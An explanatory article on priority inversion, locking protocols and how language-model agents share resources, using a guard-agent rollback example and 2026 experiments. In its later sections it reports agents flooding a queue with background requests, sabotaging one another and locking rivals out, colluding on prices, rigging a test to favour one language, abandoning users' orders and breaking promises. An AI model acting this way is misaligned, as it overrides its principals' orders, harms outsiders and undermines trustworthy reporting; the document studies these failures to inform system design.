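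Because *R* appears on both sides of the equation, the designer starts with *R* = 0 on the right and substitutes each result back in until the value stops changing. Audsley and colleagues gave the example of a task that needs 5 units of time and has a deadline of 12. One more urgent task needs 1 unit every 50, and another needs 2 units every 9. Without blocking, the values are 5, 8 and 8, so the task finishes by time 8. If a lower-priority task can also block it for 2 units, the values become 7, 10, 12 and 12. The 2 units of blocking add 4 to the response time because the 2-unit urgent task now runs a second time before the task finishes. With 3 units of blocking, the result is 13 and the task misses its deadline.

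### The guard agent's longest wait

For the guard agent, *C* is 2 minutes and no agent has a higher priority, so *R* = *C* + *B*. The calculation needs some assumptions about the model server:

- It serves calls strictly by priority, and a call already in progress delays an urgent one by a negligible amount.
- An agent that inherits a priority at a lock also gets it at the server.
- Until a low-priority agent inherits, the build agents keep it from getting any service.

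The hold times of 4, 3 and 4 minutes count as true maximums.

| Locks in the way | Rule | Blocking time B (minutes) | Response time R (minutes) | 10-minute deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | None | 30 + 4 = 34 | 36, and more if build work keeps arriving | Missed |
| Deployment | Inheritance | 4 | 6 | Met |
| All three | Inheritance | 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 | 13 | Missed |
| All three | Original ceiling protocol | Largest of 4, 3 and 4 = 4 | 6 | Met |

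Priority inheritance removes the 30 minutes of build work from the wait, but the guard agent still misses its deadline when all three locks are taken. The guard agent requests its locks one at a time, so while it waits for the deployment lock, only that lock's holder, the documentation agent, has a raised priority. The holders of the other two locks wait behind the build agents and still have all their work left when the guard agent requests their locks.

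Under the ceiling protocol, each of the three locks has the guard agent's priority as its ceiling. Once a low-priority agent holds one lock, the system refuses the other two to the other low-priority agents, so at most one lock is taken when the guard agent asks for its first. Once the guard agent holds that lock, no other agent can take the remaining ones.

This protection delays the low-priority agents. If each needed its lock six times an hour, they would need 24, 18 and 24 minutes of lock time. With separate locks, they could work in parallel and easily finish within the hour. Under the ceiling protocol they have to take turns, which would take 66 minutes.

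A simpler change is to let the guard agent request all three locks at the start. Priority inheritance would then raise all three holders to high priority at once. If the server can process their calls in parallel, the guard agent waits 4 minutes, the time the slowest holder needs, instead of 11.

The last term of the equation applies when another agent ranks above the guard agent. Suppose the server handles one agent at a time, and a more urgent monitoring agent needs it for 1 minute in every 5. The guard agent's response time rises from 6 to 8 minutes under the ceiling protocol and from 13 to 17 minutes under inheritance, because the monitoring agent gets more turns during a longer wait.

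### Preventing inversions altogether

Both protocols allow inversions but keep them short. In *Priority Inversion and Its Prevention*, Babaoglu, Marzullo and Schneider (1990) worked out what a system would need to avoid them entirely.

They took a wait-for graph of the tasks at one moment and added a priority arrow from each task to every task that ranks above it. They proved that a priority inversion exists exactly when the graph contains a loop with a single priority arrow. For example, when the guard agent waits for the lower-ranked documentation agent, a waiting arrow leads from the guard agent to the documentation agent and a priority arrow leads back. The loop can pass through several waiting tasks, so the result also covers chains.

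A designer can prevent such loops by ranking fewer pairs of tasks. Babaoglu and colleagues let two tasks have no order between them, and a wait between unranked tasks is not an inversion. The documentation and archiving agents, for instance, need no ranking against each other. The designer can also remove waits by having tasks share less, or let the system take a resource away from its holder. Taking the resource away suits databases, which can abort a transaction and undo it, but an agent may already have changed a live server, which may be hard to undo.

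Their reservation protocols instead prevent dangerous waits. A lower-priority task gets a resource only if it is certain to release it before any higher-priority task could next request it. If an urgent job needs the credential lock at 2:00 every night, a key change that takes at most 3 minutes may start at 1:56 but not at 1:58. This rule is useless for the guard agent because an alert can arrive at any moment. The guard agent could always need a lock immediately, so no low-priority agent could ever take one.

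### The dispute over priority inheritance

Some engineers think priority inheritance should not be used at all. The best-known critic is Victor Yodaiken of FSMLabs, the company behind RTLinux, a real-time system that left inheritance out of its core. His later post, *Priority Inheritance* (Yodaiken, 2005), quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, in support: "Friends don't let friends use priority inheritance". The Linux kernel adopted priority inheritance despite these objections.

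Yodaiken (2004), in *Against priority inheritance*, made four technical objections:

- **Delays add up when tasks hold several locks.** A new task that seems unrelated can join two chains of waiting tasks and lengthen the worst case for a task its programmer never considered.
- **Some resources have no single holder.** Many tasks can read from a shared lock at once, and a message channel may have no owner at all, so the system cannot tell whose priority to raise. Solaris, a version of Unix, raised only the first reader, which fails if that reader finishes before the others.
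- **Inheritance is slow.** Stopping the urgent task, raising the holder and switching back can take longer than a short critical section. Forbidding preemption for that moment is often quicker.
- **It is hard to implement correctly.** Yodaiken showed that even the 1990 rules were wrong.

The mistake is in rule 5. Suppose a low-priority agent takes the deployment lock and then the log lock. The guard agent starts waiting for the deployment lock, so the holder rises to high priority. When the holder releases the log lock, the rule returns it to the low priority it had when it took that lock. The guard agent is still waiting, but the build agents can preempt the holder again. A correct system recalculates the holder's priority at each release, based on the agents still waiting for its remaining locks. In *A Formalisation of Priority Inheritance Protocol for Correct and Efficient Implementation*,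 Zhang, Urban and Wu agreed that the original description was wrong and checked a corrected version with a theorem prover.

Locke answered an earlier version of Yodaiken's paper in 2002. He was a vice president at TimeSys, which sold a version of Linux with priority inheritance, so both men were defending their companies' designs. Locke accepted most of the technical points but rejected the conclusion. He argued that inheritance should not be banned just because engineers can misuse it, and that it had fixed the problem on Pathfinder. It can add no overhead when no task is waiting for a lock, while the immediate ceiling variant changes a task's priority twice on every use. Ceilings also require the designer to know every task that may use a lock. In a test on a heavily loaded computer, turning on inheritance in the TimeSys kernel cut the largest timing error of a regular task from 76,492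 microseconds to 52. Yodaiken replied that Locke had avoided the main point, that even correct implementations are fragile and have high overhead.

They agreed on more than the titles suggest, since both recommended sharing less, holding locks briefly and analysing critical systems in advance. Yodaiken's alternatives were to make the operation so fast that nothing can interrupt it, give each user a separate copy of the data, or send all requests to a server that handles them in order of priority.

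The objection about speed is weaker for agents, because a few microseconds of bookkeeping hardly matter when a critical section lasts minutes. The objection about ownership is stronger, because much of what agents share has no single holder. If forty agents have used up a rate limit, raising the priority of any one of them does not restore the used calls. Priority inheritance can help with the deployment lock, but quotas and budgets need other protection.

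### Agents that run in parallel

On a single processor, High stops every lower-priority task when it starts, so none of them can take a new lock while High is running. Agents run at the same time, so a low-priority agent can take the log lock while the guard agent is replacing the release. The rule that each lower-priority task delays High only once therefore doesn't hold for agents. If one maintenance agent used all three locks in turn, min(*n*, *m*) would be 1, yet it could delay the guard agent three times. With inheritance, the safe upper limit on the guard agent's wait is one critical section for each lock it requests, provided that a released lock always goes to the most urgent agent waiting.

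The immediate ceiling variant also loses its main advantage. It protects High by keeping other tasks off the processor, but raising the documentation agent's priority does not stop an agent on another machine from taking the free credential lock. The guard agent may again have to wait 11 minutes for all three locks. The original protocol still works if a single lock manager applies its test to every request, because the manager then refuses the second lock wherever the requesting agent runs. The original protocol is therefore the better fit for agents, because the extra test that added too much overhead for operating systems adds only a trivial amount for agents.

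Pauses can also lengthen a task's wait, because lower-priority tasks can take locks during each one. Sha and colleagues proved that a task that pauses *n* times can wait for up to *n* + 1 critical sections under their ceiling protocol. An agent pauses whenever it calls the model or a tool. The guard agent avoids the extra waits only because it keeps its first lock until the rollback is complete. If it released each lock before requesting the next, a low-priority agent could delay it by 4 minutes each time, even by taking a lock that the guard agent no longer needed. Three such waits plus 2 minutes of work make 14 minutes, one minute more than under inheritance.

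Real-time engineers have studied locks on several processors since the 1980s. Brandenburg (2019) surveyed their work in *Multiprocessor Real-Time Locking Protocols* and found no agreed standard. The central difficulty is that priorities cannot be compared across processors that schedule their tasks separately. If a lock holder on processor 1 inherits priority 5 from a task waiting on processor 2, a task with priority 8 on processor 1 still runs first, even though it does not use the lock and processor 2 may be idle. Brandenburg and Bastoni, in *The Case for Migratory Priority Inheritance in Linux*, identified this weakness in Linux when some tasks are restricted to certain processors.

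The same thing happens when agents use different model servers. If the guard agent has the top priority on one server and the documentation agent's calls go to another, the inherited priority may rank below that server's ordinary customer traffic. Brandenburg describes several remedies:

| Remedy | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Priority boosting | Every lock holder runs above all ordinary priorities | Urgent tasks that never use the lock also have to wait |
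| Allocation inheritance | The holder may use the waiting task's processor as well as its priority | The holder has to move to another processor |
| Central execution | One processor carries out all critical sections for a resource, on request | Every use needs a request, even when nobody else is waiting |

For agents, allocation inheritance would mean sending the documentation agent's calls to the server that the guard agent uses. The first multiprocessor protocol with a proven bound, from 1988, used central execution, which closely resembles Yodaiken's priority-ordered server. Central execution would help agents most if the agent decided what to change beforehand and the server only made the change, since the critical section would then contain no model calls.

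The order of the queue also affects the bound. If *n* tasks request the same lock at once, the last one waits for *n* − 1 critical sections under any protocol. First come, first served guarantees every task a turn, while a queue ordered by priority serves urgent tasks sooner but can starve the others. Brandenburg found that neither order is better for all workloads and suggested offering both. Yang, Wieder and Brandenburg compared the main protocols for processors that share all their tasks and found that a parallel version of the ceiling protocol had no substantial advantage over the much simpler priority inheritance.

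One early design in the survey is worth reconsidering, although later protocols did not adopt it. Each task specified the longest wait it could accept, and the system calculated the likely wait before queuing the task. If the wait would be too long, the system refused the request immediately, whereas an ordinary timeout reports failure only after the task has waited. If a guard agent learned immediately that the deployment lock would take 9 minutes, it could use that time to call a human or switch off the faulty feature.

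### When the hold time is only an estimate

All these calculations require the longest time any agent holds each lock. Brandenburg notes that without such figures, a response time generally cannot be guaranteed in advance. The 4 minutes for the documentation agent may be only the longest hold in a month of logs. On the platform Zheng and colleagues studied, one task in a hundred took about seventy times as long as the median. If the documentation agent typically held its lock for 4 minutes and its times varied as much, one hold in a hundred would last more than four and a half hours. If an agent never released the lock, any agent waiting for it would wait forever.

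The protocols still help when the times are uncertain. Whatever the documentation agent does, inheritance stops the build agents' backlog from adding to the guard agent's wait, and the original ceiling protocol limits that wait to one critical section. Both protocols limit how many critical sections can add to the wait, but how long each one lasts depends on the agents.

The designer can therefore use the equation in reverse to calculate how long the deadline allows agents to hold their locks. The guard agent has 10 minutes and needs 2 for its own work, which leaves 8 for waiting. Under the ceiling protocol, each low-priority agent may hold its lock for up to 8 minutes, twice the current estimate for the slowest agent. Under inheritance, the three limits together may not exceed 8 minutes. Limits of 3, 2 and 3 minutes would fit, but each is shorter than the agent currently needs. These limits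 protect the deadline only if the system enforces them by making an agent release its lock when its time runs out.

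## Whether agents can arrange access among themselves

The platform, the ordinary software that runs the agents and carries out their tool calls, can limit how long an agent holds a lock and decide which agent goes first. The designer could also let the agents arrange access themselves, since they can message each other to explain what they need and agree on whose turn it is. Agents that negotiated well could handle conflicts the designer had not foreseen. Several experiments from 2026 tested how well agents negotiate access.

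### Cursor's shared coordination file

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Lin reported that Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, first let agents organise themselves when it put many of them to work on one program. All the agents had equal status, and a shared file listed who was doing what. An agent read the file, claimed a task and updated its entry, while a lock kept two agents from claiming the same task.

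The agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, tried to take it when they already had it, and sometimes changed the file without it. Some failed while holding it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, and spent most of their time waiting. *Towards self-driving codebases*, a fuller account by Lin, gives the equivalent as one to three agents. More prompting did not help, and when Cursor gave the agents a tool for waiting on one another's work, they rarely used it.

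The size of the slowdown gives a rough idea of how long the agents held the lock. Suppose each task takes *w* minutes of work without the lock and *h* minutes with it. One agent working alone finishes a task every *w* + *h* minutes. However many agents there are, only one can hold the lock at a time, so together they finish at most one task every *h* minutes. Measured in lone agents, their output cannot exceed:

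```
(w + h) / h
```

If waiting for the lock explains the whole slowdown, an output of three means that each agent held the lock for a third of the time a task took, and an output of two means half. Updating one line in a list should take far less time than that, and a twenty-first agent would not have increased output. If the agents had sent their claims to a small program that updated the file for them, the lock would have been held for only a few milliseconds (*h*) per update.

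Cursor next tried optimistic concurrency control, in which agents work without locks and a write fails if the file has changed since the agent read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents were still confused, chose small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems. The lock had caused only part of the trouble, because no agent was responsible for dividing up the work.

Cursor gave the agents different roles, and needed several attempts to get them right. One version could go no faster than its slowest worker. In another, a single lead agent had so many duties that it sometimes stopped handing out tasks. In the design Cursor settled on, a planner divides the project and can appoint more planners for parts of it. Each worker has its own copy of the code and reports to its planner when it finishes. Workers never communicate with each other, and the design leaves them almost nothing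 to negotiate.

Cursor also removed an agent that had checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers were queueing for it. Cursor stopped requiring every change to be free of errors because a single typo could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once.

Workers' changes still conflicted when they were merged. Workers tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own, according to Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, from July 2026. By then, Cursor had built its own version control system, which stores and combines code changes. When two changes conflict, a neutral agent resolves the conflict. When a worker reports that a file is too large, the system blocks new changes to it until another agent has split it up.

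Cursor compared the old and new systems by having each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, with the same models. With Grok 4.5, the old system accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts in less than two hours, and Cursor then paused it. The new system had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. The most contested file had 7,771 conflicts under the old system and 47 under the new. Since the model was the same, the improvement came from the system around it. But Cursor had changed many things at once, including how planners divide the work, so it is unclear from these figures how much the neutral agent contributed. The original trial used models from late 2025, and Cursor has not reported repeating it with newer ones.

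### Letting agents choose while the platform confirms

Agents without a leader can divide work among themselves if the platform settles competing claims to a task. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine code. They had no leader and could not send one another messages. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control program git accepted one claim and the other agent had to pick another task. After two weeks and nearly $20,000 in model costs, the agents had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel.

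Like Cursor's first agents, these agents chose their own work and used locks. But each lock covered one task instead of the whole list, so an agent that did not remove its lock file would have blocked only that task. An agent that failed to claim a task could work on another instead of waiting.

The method stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which was effectively one large task. All of them hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. The remedy was again to divide the work, which Carlini did by changing the tests. An existing compiler built most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler built the rest, so different agents hit different bugs.

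Anthropic has since built a similar arrangement into its coding product, where it remains experimental and is off by default. According to the manual, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, agents pick tasks from a shared list, and the software locks the file so that only one agent gets each task. It also refuses claims on tasks whose prerequisites are unfinished. However, the software relies on agents to mark tasks as complete, and they sometimes forget. This blocks every task that depends on the finished one, much as a forgotten lock blocks other agents. The manual advises giving each agent its own set of files.

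Promises between agents are a poor substitute for enforcement. *CooperBench* (2026) gave pairs of coding agents separate features to build that might conflict, and let them communicate. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25 percent of the time, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Even when the agents communicated effectively, they did not always do what they had said they would. A lock would prevent an agent from editing a file it had promised to leave alone.

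### Dining philosophers

The dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965, is the standard test of whether a group can share resources without deadlock. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at once, nobody can get a second one.

*DPBench*, from February 2026, had language models play the philosophers, with five copies of the same model in each episode. At each step, all five acted at the same time, each choosing to take the left fork, take the right fork, release its forks or wait. A philosopher with two forks ate and released them automatically. An episode lasted up to 30 steps.

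| Player | Episodes | Deadlock | 95% interval | Meals per step, whole table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30 | 13.3% | 5.3–29.7% | 0.303 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% | 11.2–46.9% | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% | 34.2–74.2% | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% | 48.1–85.5% | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 59.1–88.2% | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5% | 0.146 |

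No model avoided deadlock more often than random play. Identical models that reason the same way tend to reach for the same side at the same time, which random players seldom do. The intervals are wide because there were so few episodes, so GPT-5.2 may be no worse than chance.

The researchers then varied messaging and memory for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks. One round of messages before each move made almost no difference, and 86.7 percent of episodes still ended in deadlock. With three rounds, none of the 20 episodes deadlocked, and with five rounds, 5 percent did. One round apparently lets the agents announce their plans but not revise them. Letting agents remember earlier steps had no detectable effect.

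Adding a paragraph to the prompt also eliminated deadlock in all 20 episodes. It told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left, which makes a full circle of waiting impossible. But this rule produced the most unequal distribution of meals in the study, with a fairness score of 0.409, where 1 means that everyone ate equally often. An ordering rule prevents deadlock without guaranteeing that any particular agent gets its turn, so an urgent agent could still starve. The number of meals and the fairness score were identical in all 20 episodes, which suggests that the agents played the same game 20 times, so the result is weaker evidence than 20 varied episodes would be.

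*DPBench* concludes that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate. The results support the claim about the protocol better than the claim about capability. Changing the protocol made a large difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the study tested longer discussions and special prompts only on that model. Under the same default protocol, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed by far more than chance would explain, so the model also matters. Newer models have since overtaken all five in the study.

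The deadlock rate is also an imperfect measure. The benchmark counts a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and nobody has two, even though a philosopher could still put one down. It also counts an episode as a deadlock if the group runs out of time. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 ate almost the same number of meals, although their deadlock rates ranged from 25 to 70 percent. All three ate about 50 percent more than the random players, who had the fewest deadlocks.

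Deadlock was less common with ten philosophers than with five, probably because the benchmark's deadlock condition requires every fork to be taken, and ten players are less likely than five to reach that state together. The rate fell from 90 to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 76.7 to 16.7 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, but it also fell from 13.3 percent to zero for random players, who do not coordinate at all. Adding agents to a company's systems gives no such protection, because two agents that take two locks in opposite orders can deadlock however many others are running.

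Even successful negotiation takes time. Three rounds of messages and a move require four model calls in a row, or 40 seconds at ten seconds per call. Each round also has to wait for the slowest participant. If the documentation agent reads its messages only after finishing a four-minute job, the guard agent waits four minutes before the discussion starts. Agents also don't always do what they announce. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only 76.2 percent of the time. If five agents each followed through at that rate, independently of one another, all five would do so only about a quarter of the time. The philosophers could tolerate some broken promises because they deadlock only when all of them go wrong together, but one broken promise about a lock on live data can be enough to cause damage.

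### Avoiding deadlock without getting anything done

In June 2026, the same two researchers, Hasan and BusiReddyGari, tested newer models in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*. The philosophers acted one after another, in a random order that changed every round, and each got five turns. A meal took three turns, two to pick up the forks and one to eat, so nobody could eat twice and a table of five could eat at most five meals.

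| Model | Deadlock | Meals per episode | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.0% | 2.6 | 0.866 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10.0% | 1.9 | 0.848 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 16.7% | 0 | 0.827 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.0% | 2.2 | 0.676 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 1.4 | 0.454 |

Mistral-Small, a small model with downloadable weights, scored better than two leading commercial models without eating a single meal. The score explains how:

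```
score = 1.0 · (no deadlock) + 0.5 · (throughput) − 0.3 · (unfairness) − 0.1 · (idling)
```

Throughput is the number of meals divided by 25, the number of turns at a table of five. Unfairness is the variance of the meal counts. If only one philosopher eats, throughput adds 0.02 to the score and unfairness subtracts 0.048, so the group would score higher if nobody ate. The same is true when two or three philosophers eat. The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on this score. Afterwards it ate less and deadlocked slightly more often, although a single training run is weak evidence.

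A company that measures only deadlocks could mistake failure for success. Agents that never request a lock never deadlock, and a rollback agent that always lets other agents go first would look successful even if it missed its deadlines. For a safety-critical agent, the important measure is how often it finishes before its deadline.

The two studies do not show whether models are improving. When philosophers took turns in *DPBench*, GPT-5.2 had no deadlocks in 20 episodes, while the newer GPT-5.4 deadlocked in more than half of its episodes in the June study. The studies used different prompts, tools and turn orders, and apparently small changes like these can matter more than the choice of model. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also did not test a simple non-AI strategy for comparison.

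### When all agents have the same idea

The tendency of similar agents to make the same choice also affects resources that many can use at once. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) explains the effect with a resource that has room for *C* users and *N* agents that want it. If each agent independently decides at random whether to try, with probability *p* = *C*/*N*, the number of attempts stays close to *C*. If the agents reason alike from the same history, their choices become correlated and the number swings more widely. For a correlation of *ρ* between any two agents, the standard formula is:

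```
variance = N · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1) · ρ]
```

If 100 agents independently decide, with even odds, whether to try for one of 50 places, the number that try has a standard deviation of 5. A correlation of 0.1 between their choices raises it to about 16.5. Independent random choice is therefore safer than careful reasoning that every agent repeats, but a platform that counts the places can do better than either by admitting exactly 50 agents.

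More capable agents are not necessarily better at arranging access among themselves. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) studied small models that decided whether to use a shared resource without being told its capacity or how many others wanted it. Greater sophistication could make the group do worse. Overload almost disappeared when the resource was abundant, so the danger is greatest when it is scarce.

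Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an extreme case in experiments where agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote background programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic does not report how many agents took part or how many jobs the system could have handled, so the amount of work lost is unknown.

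If a system picks requests at random, an agent that asks 1,800 times a minute is 1,800 times as likely to be picked as an urgent agent that asks once. Access then depends on how often an agent asks, not on its priority. A platform can prevent this by keeping one place in the queue per job and ignoring repeated requests. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents agree on common practices, but adds that the forum's success would depend on the model, the prompts and the agents' motives. Reid and colleagues point out that voluntary restraint is weak because agents that respect a shared resource soon lose out to agents that do not. They conclude that a shared authority has to enforce the limits.

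### Swarms, claims and conflicting orders

In another Anthropic experiment, swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic measured the share of proposed changes that the agents merged into the main version, and how much the agents worked on the same files.

| Model | Proposed changes merged | Work on shared files |
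|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few in large swarms; the share fell steeply as swarms grew | Agents changed the same files but often abandoned conflicting changes |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Little; agents mostly kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively much |

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 opened 980, most of which were never merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided the problem by dividing up the files among themselves, as Cursor's planners and Anthropic's manual do by design. Only Sonnet 5 had a high merge rate while its agents shared work. Telling the agents which teams to form, or appointing one of them chief executive, made little difference. All the games were bad, so a high merge rate shows only that the agents avoided interfering with one another.

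Agents work well together when they rarely need the same resource. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws and review one another's findings on a forum. If one agent missed a flaw, it did not hold up the others' work. The agents specialised and found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. However, the collaborating agents used four times as many tokens and searched more of the code. In the parts that both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

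Negotiating over priority is harder because agents have to judge what others tell them. Anthropic tested whether agents trust each other too much or too little. In one experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. In the other, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only individual members knew the decisive facts. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

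An urgent agent can suffer if the others believe a false claim of urgency from a less important agent, or if they ignore a true one because only the guard agent has seen the alert. Making agents more sceptical would reduce the first error but increase the second. Priority rules triggered automatically by the alert avoid both.

Agents can also reach agreements that harm outsiders. In a pricing game, Anthropic's agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and they matched one another's prices even without one. In the queue experiment by Huang and colleagues, pairs of agents helped each other move ahead without an explicit agreement. A guard agent that acts twice a year would be absent while the everyday agents developed such habits.

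Some conflicts leave agents nothing to share, as when Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them, and they began to interfere with one another's work. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model and recorded whether the conflict ended in a truce, by force, with all but one agent giving up, or not at all.

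| Model | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Most episodes ended by force or remained unsettled; dozens were unresolved at the end |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most of the episodes that ended did so within two hours |
| Mythos 5 | 98 percent ended in a truce |

The result for Mythos 5 is the best evidence that stronger models may learn to settle such disputes. But in some runs, the agents reached a truce only after one had locked the others out and then restored their access. Anthropic also found that a model's ability to settle disputes did not simply rise with its other abilities. Two hours is also far too long for a guard agent with a 10-minute deadline.

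A truce may not give the users what they asked for, either. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their orders. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for a test that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. Only the people who gave the orders had the authority to decide which order should stand, and in many of the other peaceful endings the agents did ask a human to step in. Huang and colleagues likewise found that when agents had incompatible requirements, a moderator that only summarised the discussion could not break the stalemate.

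### Dividing decisions between agents and platform

Negotiation is good enough when a failed agreement costs only some repeated work, the agents have other things to do meanwhile, and no deadline is shorter than the discussion. It also helps if there is plenty of whatever they share. The platform has to enforce order when two simultaneous users could damage something, when a safety-critical agent may have to wait, or when an agent could gain by ignoring the agreement. For the company with the guard agent, the decisions could be divided like this:

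| Decision | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How to divide up the help pages | The documentation agents | A clash means rewriting a page |
| Who takes the next open task | Agents choose, the platform confirms | A refused agent can take another task |
| Who gets the deployment lock | The platform, by priority | A mistake can damage the live service or delay a rollback |
| When a refused request may be repeated | The platform | Similar agents tend to retry together |
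| Which of two conflicting orders stands | The people who gave them | Neither agent has the authority to cancel the other's order |

Prompt instructions are still useful even when the platform enforces the rules. An agent that knows the order in which to take locks will make fewer requests that the lock manager has to refuse. But the lock manager should refuse an out-of-order request even if the agent gives a persuasive explanation. For the same reason, teams that share a token budget need a limit that the platform checks before each call.

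Central control can become a bottleneck too, as Cursor's merging agent did. The risk is small for a lock manager that only compares priorities. But an agent that reads and judges every change may take minutes, leaving urgent changes queued behind routine ones. The platform should settle access with fixed rules and call on a model or a human only for conflicts the rules cannot resolve.

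## Designing locks for language-model agents

In the guard-agent example, the platform grants the deployment, credential and log locks by priority. The platform's designer still has to choose what each lock covers, how long an agent may keep it, and what happens when the holder crashes or an urgent agent cannot wait. The designer can improve the system without a new protocol by having agents share less and finish their reasoning before they take a lock.

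### Sharing less

Agents that work on separate copies don't wait for one another until they merge their changes. *Position*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, cites results from CAID, a system of coding agents. CAID scored 63.3 percent when each agent had its own copy of the code and 55.5 percent without separate copies. A single agent scored 57.2 percent, so extra agents helped only when each had its own copy.

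Merging can still waste work. Chroma, a company that sells data storage for AI systems, built a swarm of agents that turn company data into a wiki. An early version used git to resolve conflicts, and Escriva's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* describes eight updates that its agents abandoned. One update was unnecessary, but agents abandoned the other seven after repeated conflicts or because another agent had changed the page after they read it. A guard agent that gave up like this would leave the bad release running.

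A live service can't be copied, but the designer can give it a single owner that handles requests in order of priority, like the server Yodaiken recommended. An urgent agent then waits only for the request in progress.

### Reasoning before locking

The documentation agent holds the deployment lock for 4 minutes. If model calls take up most of that time, the agent can move them out of the critical section:

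1. It reads the file and notes its version number, without taking the lock.
2. It calls the model as often as necessary and prepares the whole change.
3. It takes the lock and checks that the version number is still the same.
4. It writes the change and releases the lock. If the version has changed, it releases the lock without writing and starts again.

If steps 3 and 4 take two seconds and all three low-priority agents work this way, the guard agent waits at most six seconds for its three locks, even under plain priority inheritance. Its response time falls from 13 minutes to just over 2 minutes.

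The version check is essential. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) had several agents read the same customer order, call a model, and then either cancel the order or change its address. Locking each tool call separately left three inconsistencies per run with four agents and seven with eight, the same as with no locks, because the order could change while the model was running. Checking the version before each write removed the inconsistencies but rejected three writes per run with four agents and seven with eight. An agent whose write is rejected may have to repeat its reasoning.

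Version checks can also hurt an urgent agent. If a less urgent agent writes first, the urgent one has to start again, which amounts to a priority inversion without a lock. Suppose the guard agent relied on version checks, each attempt took 2 minutes, and conflicting writes arrived at random, on average *r* per minute. Five attempts fit into the 10-minute deadline, so:

```
probability of missing the deadline = (1 − e^(−2r))^5
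```

The guard agent would miss its deadline about 1 percent of the time with one conflicting write every four minutes, and 48 percent of the time with one every minute. It should therefore take its locks before it starts, while the low-priority agents use version checks. The low-priority agents, rather than the guard agent, then have to repeat their work if the rollback changes a file they have read.

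### Locking or optimistic control

In some jobs, an agent cannot separate reasoning from writing. An agent debugging a live server, for example, checks the result of each change before choosing the next, so it makes model calls between writes. Databases offer two standard methods for such cases. In two-phase locking, an agent takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it changes, and holds them all until it finishes. In optimistic concurrency control, which Cursor tried after its shared lock, an agent starts again after a conflict.

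*Position* explains the drawbacks of both locks and optimistic control for agents. While one agent reasons, others can change the shared files many times. For example, one agent reads a file and writes code that calls a function in it, while another agent renames the function. Each agent does its task correctly, but the program breaks because the new code still calls the old name. Locks would prevent this but block other agents while one reasons. Optimistic control would let every agent continue but throw away minutes of paid work after a conflict.

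According to *Position*, the better method depends on how often agents conflict and how the drawbacks of waiting compare with those of retrying. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026) recommends locks where a wasted model call is worse than a missed chance to collaborate.

The ICML paper also answers four objections to its claim that designers of agent systems should put concurrency control first:

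| Objection | Reply | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models can resolve conflicts themselves | With many agents, conflicts become almost certain, and nobody can audit coordination inside a model | Mixed: some newer models in Anthropic's experiments divided up files well, but disputes could take hours |
| Existing database methods are enough | Repeating an agent's work is far more expensive than repeating a database transaction | Supports the reply: both methods lost almost all the benefit of parallel work in tests of CoAgent |
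| It is enough if all copies eventually agree | They may agree on a result that breaks the system's rules | Depends on the task: Chroma's wiki tolerates half-finished updates, but a deployment may not |
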